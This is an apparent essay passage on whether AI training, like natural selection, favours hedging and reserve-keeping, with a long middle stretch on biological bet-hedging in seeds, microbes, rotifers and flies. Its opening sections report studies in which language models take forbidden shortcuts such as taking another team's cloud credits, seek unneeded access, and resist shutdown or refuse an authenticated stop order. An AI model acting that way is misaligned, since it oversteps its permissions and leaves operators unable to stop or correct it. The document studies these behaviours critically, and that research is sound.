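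The most direct evidence would be an AI system that gathered resources, kept its options open or resisted being stopped when its task didn't require it. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They built InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. A second language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour.

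*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same scenarios to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. After that, it was trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

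| Stage of training | Scenarios with instrumental behaviour, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 (25%) |
| After learning from preferences | 29 (38%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46%) |
| Reinforcement learning, final | 9 (12%) |

The rate should have kept rising if reinforcement learning steadily strengthened instrumental reasoning, but it did not. Alparslan and colleagues tested a larger model of the same family only before and after reinforcement learning, and its rate fell from 36 to 22 per cent. They suggest that rewarding correct mathematics and code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or protect itself.

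The figures are rough. A second judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of the answers on average, and on only 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. If the later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have been cut off before they settled on a plan.

InstrumentalEval also measures what a model writes rather than what it does, and some of its scenarios practically request the behaviour. One invites the model to describe steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model could describe a scheming machine because the prompt resembles the opening of a story about one. Alparslan and colleagues found that the tone of the prompts explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores and didn't account for the decline. Tone is therefore unlikely to explain the change during training,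 but imitation could still be the source of the behaviour at every stage.

### Taking shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what models do, rather than what they say, by giving ten of them seven realistic office tasks on a simulated computer. In one task, a team is about to run out of credit for its cloud services. The official procedure is to scale the services back and request an extension. The shortcut is to take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. Each task came in eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent.

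The differences between versions are more informative than the total:

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

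The dramatic stakes made no difference, although they should have if the models were acting out a familiar story about a desperate machine. Models took a permitted shortcut in 8 per cent of runs when it was useful and in fewer than 1 per cent when it was not. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this difference, which is the best evidence in these studies that language models sometimes choose such means because they are useful.

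But the means were useful for the task the models had been given. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited all 86 cases and found evidence in 83 that the model had taken the shortcut to get its task done. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first. This looks more like an employee bending the rules to meet a deadline than an agent building up reserves for its own purposes. The behaviour also varied widely between models, with two Gemini models accounting for 57 of the 86 shortcuts and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 taking none. In one blocked version of the cloud task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

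Clearer instructions helped too. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report the problem.

### Gathering more than the task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) came closer to testing for power-seeking in the sense of taking more than a task requires. Seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer and worked through ten tasks in a row. Each model did this ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 task attempts across all models. A language model looked for actions that went beyond the task, such as acquiring unnecessary access or resources, and flagged 51 attempts. Human reviewers upheld 40 of these, or 1.4 per cent of all attempts. The corrected rates for individual models ranged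 from zero to 5.6 per cent.

The reviewers read only a sample of the attempts that the judge had passed, so they could have missed subtler cases. But in a separate check, where the researchers told a model outright to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs.

Some instructions included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. If self-preservation were driving the behaviour, this threat should have made it more common. The judge flagged 2 per cent of attempts without the threat, 1 per cent with it, and about 2 per cent when the researchers combined it with a notice that they would check for cheating. These differences are too small to show that the threat had any effect.

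Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because after finishing a task it would sometimes guess what the next one in the queue required and start on it without instructions. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, a model's tendency to treat its own inventions as fact. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to showing a survival motive. When its pass rate stood at 69 per cent, it said it would repair some earlier failures to get above 70. But it was open about what it was doing, and its instructions also encouraged a higher pass rate.

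The low rates are reassuring about these models in this setting, but they are a limited test of the theory. An agent whose work ends after ten short tasks has little use for a reserve. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that instrumental behaviour may need days or weeks to emerge, and both their study and *Instrumental Choices* predate the most capable models of late 2026.

### Refusing to stop

The figures are much higher in tests where someone tries to stop a model. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5,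 but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept an interruption, and they may have misjudged which took priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation on three models. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained exactly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when they told the model it was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it, which should have made an agent that wanted to survive resist harder.

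Azarm and colleagues likewise sent their models a security alert mid-task, ordering them to abandon the work. The alert carried a code that the models' original instructions had identified as genuine. GPT-5.2 refused to stop in about 40 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70 per cent. GPT-5.2 demanded signed credentials. Claude reasoned that the alert must be a trick because it came as a user message rather than a system message, although the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message at that point.

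A model that has learned to be wary of impostors would behave the same way, so these refusals are poor evidence of a wish to keep running. They are still a safety problem, because an operator needs a valid order to work whatever the model's reasons for doubting it. Grok 4's result best fits a survival motive, since it refused twice as often when its instructions contained the threat of termination. But with only ten runs under each set of instructions, that increase could easily be due to chance.

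## Field and laboratory evidence on who carries the hedge

It is hard to tell a survival motive from a misread instruction even when a language model's output includes reasons for its behavior. Biologists who study hedging usually have no such explanations to work from, because they mostly study seeds, spores and bacteria. They can observe whether genetically identical individuals differ, whether the difference follows a cue, and how each kind fares from year to year. In most well-studied cases, the hedge consists of differences among individuals. In a few, a single parent or body contains the full range of variation, and these cases are harder to reconcile with the objection.

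An animal motivated to keep a reserve will work to replace it if someone takes it away, and will try a second route if the first is blocked. Researchers testing for bet-hedging don't usually look for this behaviour, because the theory makes no prediction about it.

### The standard of proof

To show that a trait is a hedge, researchers have to find both a cost in arithmetic mean fitness and a gain in geometric mean fitness. Measuring the cost requires comparing the trait with an unhedged alternative, which may no longer exist in nature. The gain shows up only over many generations, including some bad ones. If each year has a one in ten chance of being disastrous, a five-year field study has a 59 per cent chance of missing every disastrous year, and a twenty-year study has a 12 per cent chance.

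Simons (2011), in *Modes of response to environmental change and the elusive empirical evidence*, reviewed more than 100 studies covering 16 phyla and sorted them into six grades of evidence. García-Roger, Carmona and Serra (2016), in *Modes, mechanisms and evidence of bet hedging in rotifer diapause traits*, give a version of the scale that runs roughly as follows:

| Grade | What researchers have shown |
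|---|---|
| I | A trait that could be a hedge |
| II | Unpredictable variation in the environment, or variation in the trait within a genotype or between populations |
| III | Both of these |
| IV | Different forms of the trait lead to different fitness |
| V | The trait gives an advantage when conditions fluctuate unpredictably |
| VI | The amount of hedging matches the degree of unpredictability |

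Simons concluded that plausible hedges are probably everywhere and that the evidence for them is mostly in the weaker grades. Later assessments are similar. *Multiple-batch spawning as a bet-hedging strategy in highly stochastic environments* (Hočevar, Hutchings and Kuparinen, 2021) reports that few studies reach the top three grades and that most that do are about plants. García-Roger and colleagues found 16 publications from 1970 to 2014 that connected hedging with dormancy in rotifers (microscopic pond animals), and placed the best-supported trait at grade III.

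Variation within a population is weak evidence of bet-hedging. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, point out that a mixed population may consist of different genotypes, each suited to its own conditions, with no genotype randomizing. Genetically identical cells can also specialize even when the environment is perfectly stable. For microbes, *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* therefore lists stricter requirements, which it describes as generally accepted. The cells must share one genotype and switch reversibly between states, and the environment must change so unpredictably that the burden of sensing the change would plausibly outweigh the benefit.

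None of the six grades concerns what an individual perceives or tries to get. A trait could reach grade VI through a random mechanism as simple as a biased coin toss.

### Desert annuals

The longest field record comes from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona, where Lawrence Venable and colleagues have followed winter annuals since the early 1980s. In 2007 Venable compared ten species. Some do about equally well in most years, while others flourish in wet winters and fail in dry ones. If dormancy is a hedge, the species with more variable success should germinate a smaller share of their seeds each year. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* reports that they did so over 21 years of data.

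That is a correlation across a handful of species, which differ in other ways too. In 2014 Jennifer Gremer and Venable used the field records to estimate how each of 12 species would fare with different germination fractions. Dormancy met the criteria for bet-hedging in all 12. Their models predicted fractions close to those in the field, but only when the models allowed for crowding among seedlings. So the benefit of dormancy seems to depend on competition as well as bad weather.

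Simons had earlier tested a shorter-term version of the same idea in *Lobelia inflata*, a North American wildflower whose seeds germinate at scattered times within a season. Simons manipulated germination in a field experiment and measured survival for 70 intervals over five seasons. The best time to germinate differed sharply between seasons, enough to account for the amount of scatter in the species' germination.

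Unlike the seeds in Cohen's model, which germinate at random, real seeds respond to moisture and temperature. Simons (2014) expects such plasticity to evolve together with hedging, since environments vary in both predictable and unpredictable ways. But cues leave much of the variation in germination unexplained. When researchers tested seeds from eight Sonoran species, many viable seeds stayed dormant under every combination of summer weather, germination temperature, day length and date, and usually fewer than half sprouted. This is good evidence of hedging, but it does little to show that any seed was protecting its own prospects.

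### Random switching in microbes

Biologists call the slow-growing bacteria that survive an antibiotic "persisters". In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues filmed single cells of *Escherichia coli* growing in narrow channels before, during and after a dose of ampicillin. They traced each survivor back through the film and confirmed that its growth had slowed before the drug arrived.

Balaban's group distinguished persisters that arise spontaneously while the population is growing from those that form when food runs out and are slow to resume growing when it returns. The second kind responds to a cue, but running out of food doesn't indicate whether an antibiotic is coming. In both cases, most of a persister's sister cells, which have the same genes and share the same broth, keep dividing. Lennon and colleagues attribute persisters to chance variation in gene expression.

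Dormancy can greatly reduce the number of descendants a cell leaves. A *Bacillus* cell needs about eight hours to form a spore. In good conditions, a cell that kept dividing every 20 minutes would leave nearly 17 million descendants in that time.

Waking can be random too. Under the "scout hypothesis" described by Lennon and colleagues, a few dormant cells wake without any cue. A scout that finds bad conditions may die or go dormant again, and one that finds good conditions can signal to the rest. Each scout commits itself before it has information about the conditions, and most of the option value goes to the cells that stayed dormant, even though from outside the population looks like it is gathering information before committing itself.

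Persisters show that random switching exists, but not how it evolved. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) observed it evolving. They kept 12 populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* under conditions that continually favoured new forms. At first the populations adapted through a series of mutants, each replacing the last. Then, in two of the 12, a genotype arose whose cells switched rapidly and at random between forms, so that some always had the form that the next round would favour. Scoop (2009) reported that nine mutations separated these genotypes from their ancestors.

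This is about as direct as evidence for an adaptive origin can be. It is weaker evidence of how often hedging evolves in nature, because the researchers designed a regime that rewarded it. *Exclusion rules, bottlenecks and the evolution of bet-hedging* (Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues, 2010) describes the two features that theorists had identified: rules that exclude certain forms, and bottlenecks that let only a few cells through. Even so, ten populations never evolved the switch.

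Each cell took one form or the other, and those with the wrong form lost out. The press report describes some cells as having "the capacity to pre-empt the environmental change", which sounds like foresight. Evidence of anything like a motive would have to start with cells that changed form more often when an environmental change was more likely, and even that would show only plasticity.

Some microbes hedge by building up reserves. *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that genetically identical cells of *Haematococcus pluvialis* split reversibly into mobile and non-mobile forms, whatever the conditions. The mobile cells grow faster, while the non-mobile ones thicken their walls and stockpile energy-rich compounds. The stockpiling belongs to a form that the cell entered by chance, since its mobile twin in the same water has no such stores. Someone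 who examined only the non-mobile cell might mistake its stores for insurance.

When food runs out, starvation triggers a response in a whole clone of social amoebae, but chance determines which cells gather into a multicellular body that produces hardy spores and which stay single. Most cells gather, and the spores can last for months without food. However, *An evolutionarily significant unicellular strategy in response to starvation* calculates that if food soon returns, a single cell can divide up to eight times before a spore gets started, which gives it a 256-fold lead. Whether a spore or a single cell does better depends on how long the famine lasts, and the cells cannot predict that.

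### Evolving more or less dormancy

Dormancy can evolve in the laboratory. Graham, Smith and Simons (2014), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, tested Cohen's rule against its main rival in a bread mould whose spores either germinate or stay dormant. If selection maximizes arithmetic mean fitness, dormancy should disappear whenever fewer than half of all years are bad. If it maximizes geometric mean fitness, as in Cohen's rule, the dormant share should rise in step with the frequency of bad years.

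The experimenters exposed 88 separately evolving samples from 12 genetic lineages to five regimes with different frequencies of bad years. The dormant share rose or fell, depending on where a lineage had started, and ended up in proportion to the frequency of bad years. An attraction to safety as such would not explain the decreases. Where bad years were rare, selection removed dormancy whose benefits no longer outweighed its drawbacks. Few other studies come as close to the top of Simons's scale.

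A female of the rotifer *Brachionus plicatilis* normally clones herself. When the water gets crowded, some females produce sexual daughters, whose fertilized eggs lie dormant in the mud after the pond dries out. Starting sexual reproduction early secures some eggs in case the season is short, but it slows the growth of the clone. In most species studied, no more than about 30 per cent of females reproduce sexually at any time, although all the females in a clone have the same genes. In one model that García-Roger and colleagues cite, the best strategy in an unpredictable pond was for 14 per cent of females to reproduce sexually, starting at 70 animals per litre. Crowding triggers the clone's hedging, but something else determines which females reproduce sexually.

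*Ecological genomics of adaptation to unpredictability in experimental rotifer populations* (Tarazona, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) reports on six laboratory populations, each founded with the same 270 clones from nine ponds. Three lived through seasons of predictable length and three through seasons of unpredictable length. After seven cycles, the populations with unpredictable seasons began sexual reproduction earlier, and a smaller fraction of their dormant eggs hatched. Of the 6,107 genetic markers examined, 76 showed signs of selection, but only three of these differed between the two regimes, and most of the rest reflected adaptation to the laboratory. Tarazona and colleagues warn that they tested only one pattern of unpredictable seasons, so they can't conclude that the rotifers adapted to unpredictability as such.

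According to *Gene expression in diapausing rotifer eggs*, the egg stays dormant for an internally fixed period even in good conditions, and outside cues can wake it only after that. García-Roger and colleagues leave open whether each mother produces only one kind of egg, so that the mixture exists only across the clone, or produces a mixture herself. By Grafen's argument about mothers who toss coins, selection in a large population would hardly distinguish between the two.

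Other searches for bet-hedging have failed. In *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects*, nematode worms evolved under unpredictable spells without oxygen. Theory predicted that mothers would evolve to vary how much glycogen, a stored sugar, they gave their eggs, but there was little sign of this, and the variation may even have shrunk. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* found no such link in annual killifishes, which seemed good candidates because they live in temporary pools.

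### Animals that want something

Fruit flies have preferences, which brings them closer to having motives than seeds or spores. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found striking differences among individual flies in their attraction to light and warmth. They simulated survival and reproduction with real weather data and found that hedging could outperform a strategy in which offspring inherited their parents' preferences. If preferences were inherited, a cool spring, for example, would favour flies that seek warmth, and their offspring would suffer in the summer heat. The model implied that flies should not pass their individual preferences to their offspring, and breeding tests confirmed this.

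If this is a hedge, it works through what individuals want. One fly wants warmth and another wants shade, but there is no sign that either wants their preferences to differ. Heller and Nehama's model predicts the same pattern for attitudes to risk, and in flies researchers can measure the choices individuals make.

The evidence is still incomplete. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* compared flies from Finland, where light and temperature fluctuate more, with flies from Kenya. The strains differed in how much individual flies varied in their preference for light, and this difference persisted in the laboratory. The paper places its evidence in the first three of Simons's grades, and only speculates that a fly's preference for light affects its reproductive success.

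The great tits of Wytham Woods, near Oxford, lay fewer eggs than would maximize their average output, and are a familiar candidate for conservative hedging. McInerney recounts in *How Animals Play the Odds* that Boyce and Perrins supported this reading in 1987 and that critics have attacked it. If this reading is right, each female does play safe, but she does so by limiting her reproduction, which is very different from gathering resources.

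Tal and Tran mention a case closer to the inference, squirrels that hoard nuts for winters of uncertain length. A store of nuts is a reserve in the ordinary sense, and a squirrel may well be motivated to build it. The hoard is insurance, like a small bird's fat, rather than a hedge, unless squirrels store more than is best for their own average success or the same genotype makes some of them store for a long winter and others for a short one.

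### One parent, many fates

In hundreds of flowering plant species, a single mother makes two or more kinds of seed or fruit. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms* (Gianella, Bradford and Guzzon, 2021) describes *Aethionema arabicum*, a small relative of cabbage that makes two kinds of fruit. One kind splits open and drops sticky seeds that sprout quickly near the mother. The other stays closed around a dormant seed and travels on rain or wind. The plant changes the proportions of the two kinds in response to temperature, so plasticity adjusts the hedge. The cactus *Mammillaria hernandezii* keeps some of its seeds inside its body and releases them in later years.

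Each of these mothers produces the whole spread herself, contrary to the simplest form of the objection. A cactus that holds seeds in its tissues has a reserve, and the timing of their release can depend on rain. But the reserve consists of offspring, and it doesn't help the mother survive or give her more choices of her own.

Atlantic cod are a similar case in an animal. A large female releases her eggs in as many as 21 batches over a season. Hočevar and colleagues simulated cod that spawn in batches and cod that release all their eggs at once, under 20 combinations of average danger and fluctuation, running each 50 times. Later batches survived slightly less well, down to 89 per cent of the first batch's survival. Spawning in batches met the definition of bet-hedging only in the harshest and most variable conditions. In stable conditions, it gave a lower geometric mean than spawning once.

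The simulation is a limited test of who hedges because it drew the fate of each batch separately for every female, which made most of the risk idiosyncratic. Among some 5,300 fish, such luck should nearly cancel out, as it does for Starrfelt and Kokko's mothers with two nests. Hočevar and colleagues concede that the risk in their setting may have been partly idiosyncratic, but argue that it also varied from season to season. A model in which one storm destroyed every batch in the water that week would be a better test.

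A female cod may also spawn in batches because there are physical limits on how many eggs she can shed at once. In the model, the number of batches depends on her length, from about four at 40 centimetres to 21 at one metre, and not on the coming season. There would be more reason to say that she was keeping her options open if she delayed some batches after detecting danger, or held eggs back until conditions improved.

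### Different cells in one body

In an immune system, individual cells may carry the hedge, rather than individual animals. An animal doesn't know which infection will come next, and its cells need time to recognize one and respond. Tate and Van Cleve (2022), in *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems*, suggest that some immune systems deal with this by making varied cells in advance.

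Helper T cells, which coordinate the immune response, normally commit to fighting one type of infection. One kind directs the attack on viruses and another the attack on parasites such as worms, and each suppresses the other. Full commitment clears a single infection fastest but can be disastrous if a second one arrives. For example, African buffalo with worms are more vulnerable to tuberculosis. A body that kept making some cells of the wrong kind would clear most infections more slowly but avoid the worst failures. Because immune cells multiply exponentially, this tradeoff could raise the cells' geometric mean growth rate.

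Bet-hedging in the immune system is so far mostly a proposal. Tate and Van Cleve know of only one immune phenomenon that researchers have investigated as bet-hedging. It involves macrophages, cells that engulf microbes and digest them in compartments. The acidity of these compartments varies widely, and a level that kills one microbe may suit another. Other candidates don't meet the definition. For instance, some B cells release crude antibodies early while others refine better ones, but the crude antibodies only help hold off the infection until the better ones are ready.

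It is also unclear whether the macrophages' variety would serve the fitness of the cell or of the animal. Differences among its cells protect the animal, as differences among seeds protect a lineage, and no single cell has that protection. But the animal, unlike a lineage, is an individual, so here an individual benefits from the variety. If varied cells raise the animal's own expected number of offspring, the variety is insurance for the animal, even if it counts as bet-hedging among the cells. In either case the animal does nothing to obtain it, and can have a well-diversified immune system without being inclined to diversify anything else.

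## What gradient training selects, and over what it averages

Bet-hedging evolves in seeds and bacteria because their numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so rare disasters count more heavily in selection than they would in an ordinary average. If they counted in the same way in training, bet-hedging would be a reasonable guide to what training produces. That depends on whether training contains anything like a lineage, and on how it combines good results with bad ones.

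### Looking for a lineage

One way to draw the comparison is to treat a network's weights as the genotype and its episodes as the individuals. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. Thousands of episodes use the same weights, much as thousands of seeds share a genotype, and their scores determine how the weights change. The same bad luck can also affect many episodes at once, for instance when a faulty grading program marks every answer in a batch wrong. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the episode interacts with the environment, and the weights carry any adaptations that training produces.

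But episodes leave no offspring. After a disastrous batch, the optimizer makes a poor update or none, and the next batch still starts with a working network. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the weights from earlier in training, and can go back to one if a run goes wrong. Nothing in training corresponds to the year in which every seed germinates and dies. Training also usually involves no rival genotype, because it adjusts a single set of weights.

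One could also treat the deployed copies of a model as the individuals. A flaw in the weights then affects every copy at once, which is the aggregate risk in Lo and Zhao's model. But copies with identical weights have no heritable differences for selection to act on, and a copy that handles a conversation well doesn't produce more copies. That could change if copies kept separate notes or instructions and people chose the most successful ones to duplicate.

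Successive versions of a model look more like generations, and a company may abandon a model family after one bad enough failure. But people decide which systems to build and release. As *The Selfish Machine* points out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly varied copies of itself. People also borrow ideas from rival families and redesign large parts of a system at once, which mixes the lines of descent. There are also few generations. If each version had a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that ended its family, a family of ten versions would have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. Selection could not favour families that guarded against such a disaster until many others had failed.

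### Adding rewards and multiplying offspring

Standard reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of an episode. In its basic form, called policy gradient, the optimizer makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. On average, these adjustments point in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, a standard result restated in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025). To reduce noise without changing the average direction, developers usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of the other attempts.

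Suppose a network controlled germination in Cohen's desert and its reward was the number of seeds that each seed left. In the earlier example, a germinating seed leaves 5 on average and a dormant one 0.8. The expected reward therefore rises with the share that germinates, and training would push that share to 100 per cent. A lineage whose seeds all germinated would die out in the first bad year, whereas the network would get a reward of zero and training would continue.

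An idealized learner shows the difference more exactly. Imagine that it chooses between Okasha's two options, a sure 5 and an even chance of 9 or 1, and that after each round it multiplies the weight it gives each option by

exp(step size × reward)

With a step size of 0.1, a reward of 5 multiplies an option's weight by 1.65, a reward of 9 by 2.46 and a reward of 1 by 1.11. Over one good round and one bad round, both options' weights grow by a factor of 2.72, because the growth depends exponentially on the sum of the rewards, and 9 + 1 equals 5 + 5. The learner therefore has no systematic tendency towards either option. Offspring numbers multiply directly, and 9 × 1 is less than 5 × 5, so selection favours the sure 5 when everyone shares the same luck.

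The two weights can still become very unequal under a tie of this kind. Each round raises or lowers their ratio by a factor of about 1.5, so after 100 rounds the ratio has typically changed more than 50-fold. Either option may crowd out the other in a particular run, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009), in *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations*, prove that learners of this type eventually abandon any strategy whose expected payoff is always lower than that of some alternative, however large the random shocks to payoffs. The learners keep a running total of each strategy's payoffs and choose strategies with higher totals exponentially more often. In the standard model of natural selection under aggregate shocks, earlier researchers could prove that such strategies disappear only if the shocks were small enough.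 The difference comes from a term equal to half the variance, the same penalty as in Gillespie's formula for aggregate risk.

Imitation gives yet another result. *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2014) models people who copy others in proportion to their current success, such as commuters choosing a route. If two strategies have the same average payoff, each one's chance of surviving equals its initial share of the population, regardless of how much its payoffs vary. Imitation, exponential learning and natural selection all follow the replicator equation when there is no noise. They follow different equations when random shocks affect everyone alike, and bet-hedging evolves under such shocks.

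These theorems describe simple learners, whereas a neural network tries only some of its options, and an update that improves one behaviour can alter many others. But the result that Walder and Karkhanis restate also applies to networks, and it contains no penalty for variance.

### What developers do to the score

In practice, developers often transform rewards before using them, which can make training sensitive to risk again. A common method takes several attempts at the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the attempts in a batch take the sure reward of 5, half take a gamble, and all the gambles have the same outcome. After this normalization, whichever option did better scores +1 and the other −1, regardless of the margin.

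Each gamble in the following table has an average of 5:

| Gamble, compared with a sure 5 | Selection on offspring numbers | Plain average reward | Normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 1, equally likely | Sure 5 wins | Tie | Tie |
| 5.5 nine times in ten, otherwise 0.5 | Sure 5 wins | Tie | Gamble wins |
| 41 one time in ten, otherwise 1 | Sure 5 wins | Tie | Sure 5 wins |

Normalizing rewards makes training sensitive to how often an option wins. This discourages long shots, but it also encourages gambles that usually win slightly and occasionally lose badly. Bet-hedging evolves because natural selection acts against the second kind of gamble. Normalized rewards can therefore make a system less cautious than biology would lead us to expect.

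Some developers clip the reward itself. With a cap of 6, the gamble on 9 or 1 would average only 3.5, less than the sure 5. The cap makes returns concave, so caution raises the average score of a single episode, much as insurance raises a risk-averse buyer's expected utility. Other methods clip the update, limiting how far it can change the probability of an action. This reduces the influence of a single lucky result but doesn't make training consistently favor safer actions.

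Even when gains compound within a task, whether training selects for hedging depends on what the developers score. Suppose Kelly's gambler wins each race with probability 0.6, and the reward is the size of the purse after ten races. Staking everything each time multiplies the expected purse by 6.2, while staking a fifth multiplies it by about 1.5. Staking everything therefore maximises expected reward, although it leads to ruin in more than 99 runs out of 100. If the reward were the logarithm of the purse, staking a fifth would be best.

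Actual training might still discourage staking everything. A batch of 16 such attempts has only a 9 per cent chance of containing a winning run. If almost every attempt ended in ruin, training could settle on smaller stakes long before it sampled one of the rare wins that make the average so high. This caution would come from limited sampling and would weaken as the number of attempts grew.

### The logarithm in pretraining

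Before reinforcement learning, developers train language models to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The usual score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Raising the average score is the same as raising the geometric mean of the probabilities, so this stage of training averages as natural selection does.

Suppose that a sentence continues with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent. If a model assigns those probabilities, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the words that occur is 0.54. The mean drops to 0.25 for a model that gives "tea" 99 per cent, and for one that gives it 100 per cent, it falls to zero the first time "coffee" appears. Giving no probability to a word that occurs is like letting every seed germinate before a drought. The best model divides its probability in proportion to the frequencies,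 much as Cohen's best lineage divides its seeds when yields are large.

Next-word prediction comes closest to the mathematics of bet-hedging of all the common forms of gradient training, but it doesn't reward keeping anything in reserve. The spread of probabilities is just an accurate prediction. Each sample from the model is one word, so the variety appears only across many samples.

Reinforcement learning can remove that variety. If a model earned 1 for guessing the next word correctly and 0 otherwise, always answering "tea" would earn 0.70 on average, while giving each word in proportion to its probability would earn 0.58. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar loss of variety. A system trained with a simple policy-gradient method succeeded more often overall than the pretrained system it started from, but it solved fewer test configurations when allowed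 many attempts at each. A system trained with proximal policy optimization, a more elaborate method, also solved fewer than the pretrained system when allowed many attempts.

### Scoring several attempts together

Hedging across samples can return if developers score a set of attempts by its best member. Suppose that a problem yields to method A with probability 0.6 and otherwise to method B, and that a model makes two independent attempts without knowing which will work. If it always uses A, it solves the problem 60 per cent of the time, because the second attempt only repeats the first. If it uses A in 60 per cent of its attempts, at least one attempt succeeds 76 per cent of the time:

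0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.76

No other fixed probability does better. With a single attempt, the same mixture would succeed only 52 per cent of the time. An attempt that uses B is less likely to succeed than one that uses A, and it contains no fallback. The hedge comes from the differences between attempts, as it does with seeds.

The hedge also depends on repeated attempts with the same option tending to succeed or fail together. If A had an independent 60 per cent chance of working on each attempt, and B an independent 40 per cent chance, two attempts with A would succeed 84 per cent of the time, and replacing one of them with B would lower that figure. Starrfelt and Kokko's distinction between individual variance and correlation therefore applies to sampled answers as well as to animals.

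Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Walder and Karkhanis train models to raise it directly by changing how much credit each attempt receives. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and the developers want to raise pass@4. If none of the eight is correct, none earns any credit. If one is correct, each wrong attempt earns 43 per cent as much credit as the correct one. If four are correct, each wrong attempt earns 97 per cent as much as a correct one. Once a set of four is very likely to contain a correct answer, training therefore puts little pressure on the model to make every attempt alike.

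Their results on a benchmark of mathematics problems show the trade-off:

| Model | Attempts scored together in training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

Single attempts get slightly worse while sets of attempts get better, which resembles the trade-off in bet-hedging. Walder and Karkhanis also found that changing *k* during training could improve both figures, so the trade-off is not inevitable. They describe earlier work in which random exploration is the best policy when rewards are uncertain and only the best of several attempts counts, as in the example with methods A and B.

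Scoring sets of attempts together can make each attempt bolder. In one of their toy problems, reward rises as a number approaches 1 and drops to zero above it, like the cliff in Haaland and colleagues' model of laying dates. A policy scored on single attempts should aim well below 1. As more attempts count together, the best aim moves closer to 1, because a few failures matter less if one attempt lands just below it. Each attempt therefore has less margin for error than ordinary training would give it.

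Work on such objectives has continued. Ordinary training on checkable answers does not reward diversity among correct solutions, since a model that always uses one valid method scores as well as one that uses several. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this by spreading the training signal among the correct answers, and it raised pass@k for three models on five mathematics benchmarks. *POPE* (2026) tried a pass@k objective to stop training from perfecting performance on some problems at the expense of others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a new way to estimate the updates for the graded-score version, which Walder and Karkhanis had already developed, so that training is steadier. This research aims to find solutions to hard problems, and the variety it rewards is among answers.

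### Reserves within one episode

A model that could try method A, see it fail and then try B would always solve the problem. Ordinary reward for a single episode would then favour keeping enough time for the second try, because the saved time helps within that same episode. Nobody would need to score attempts together.

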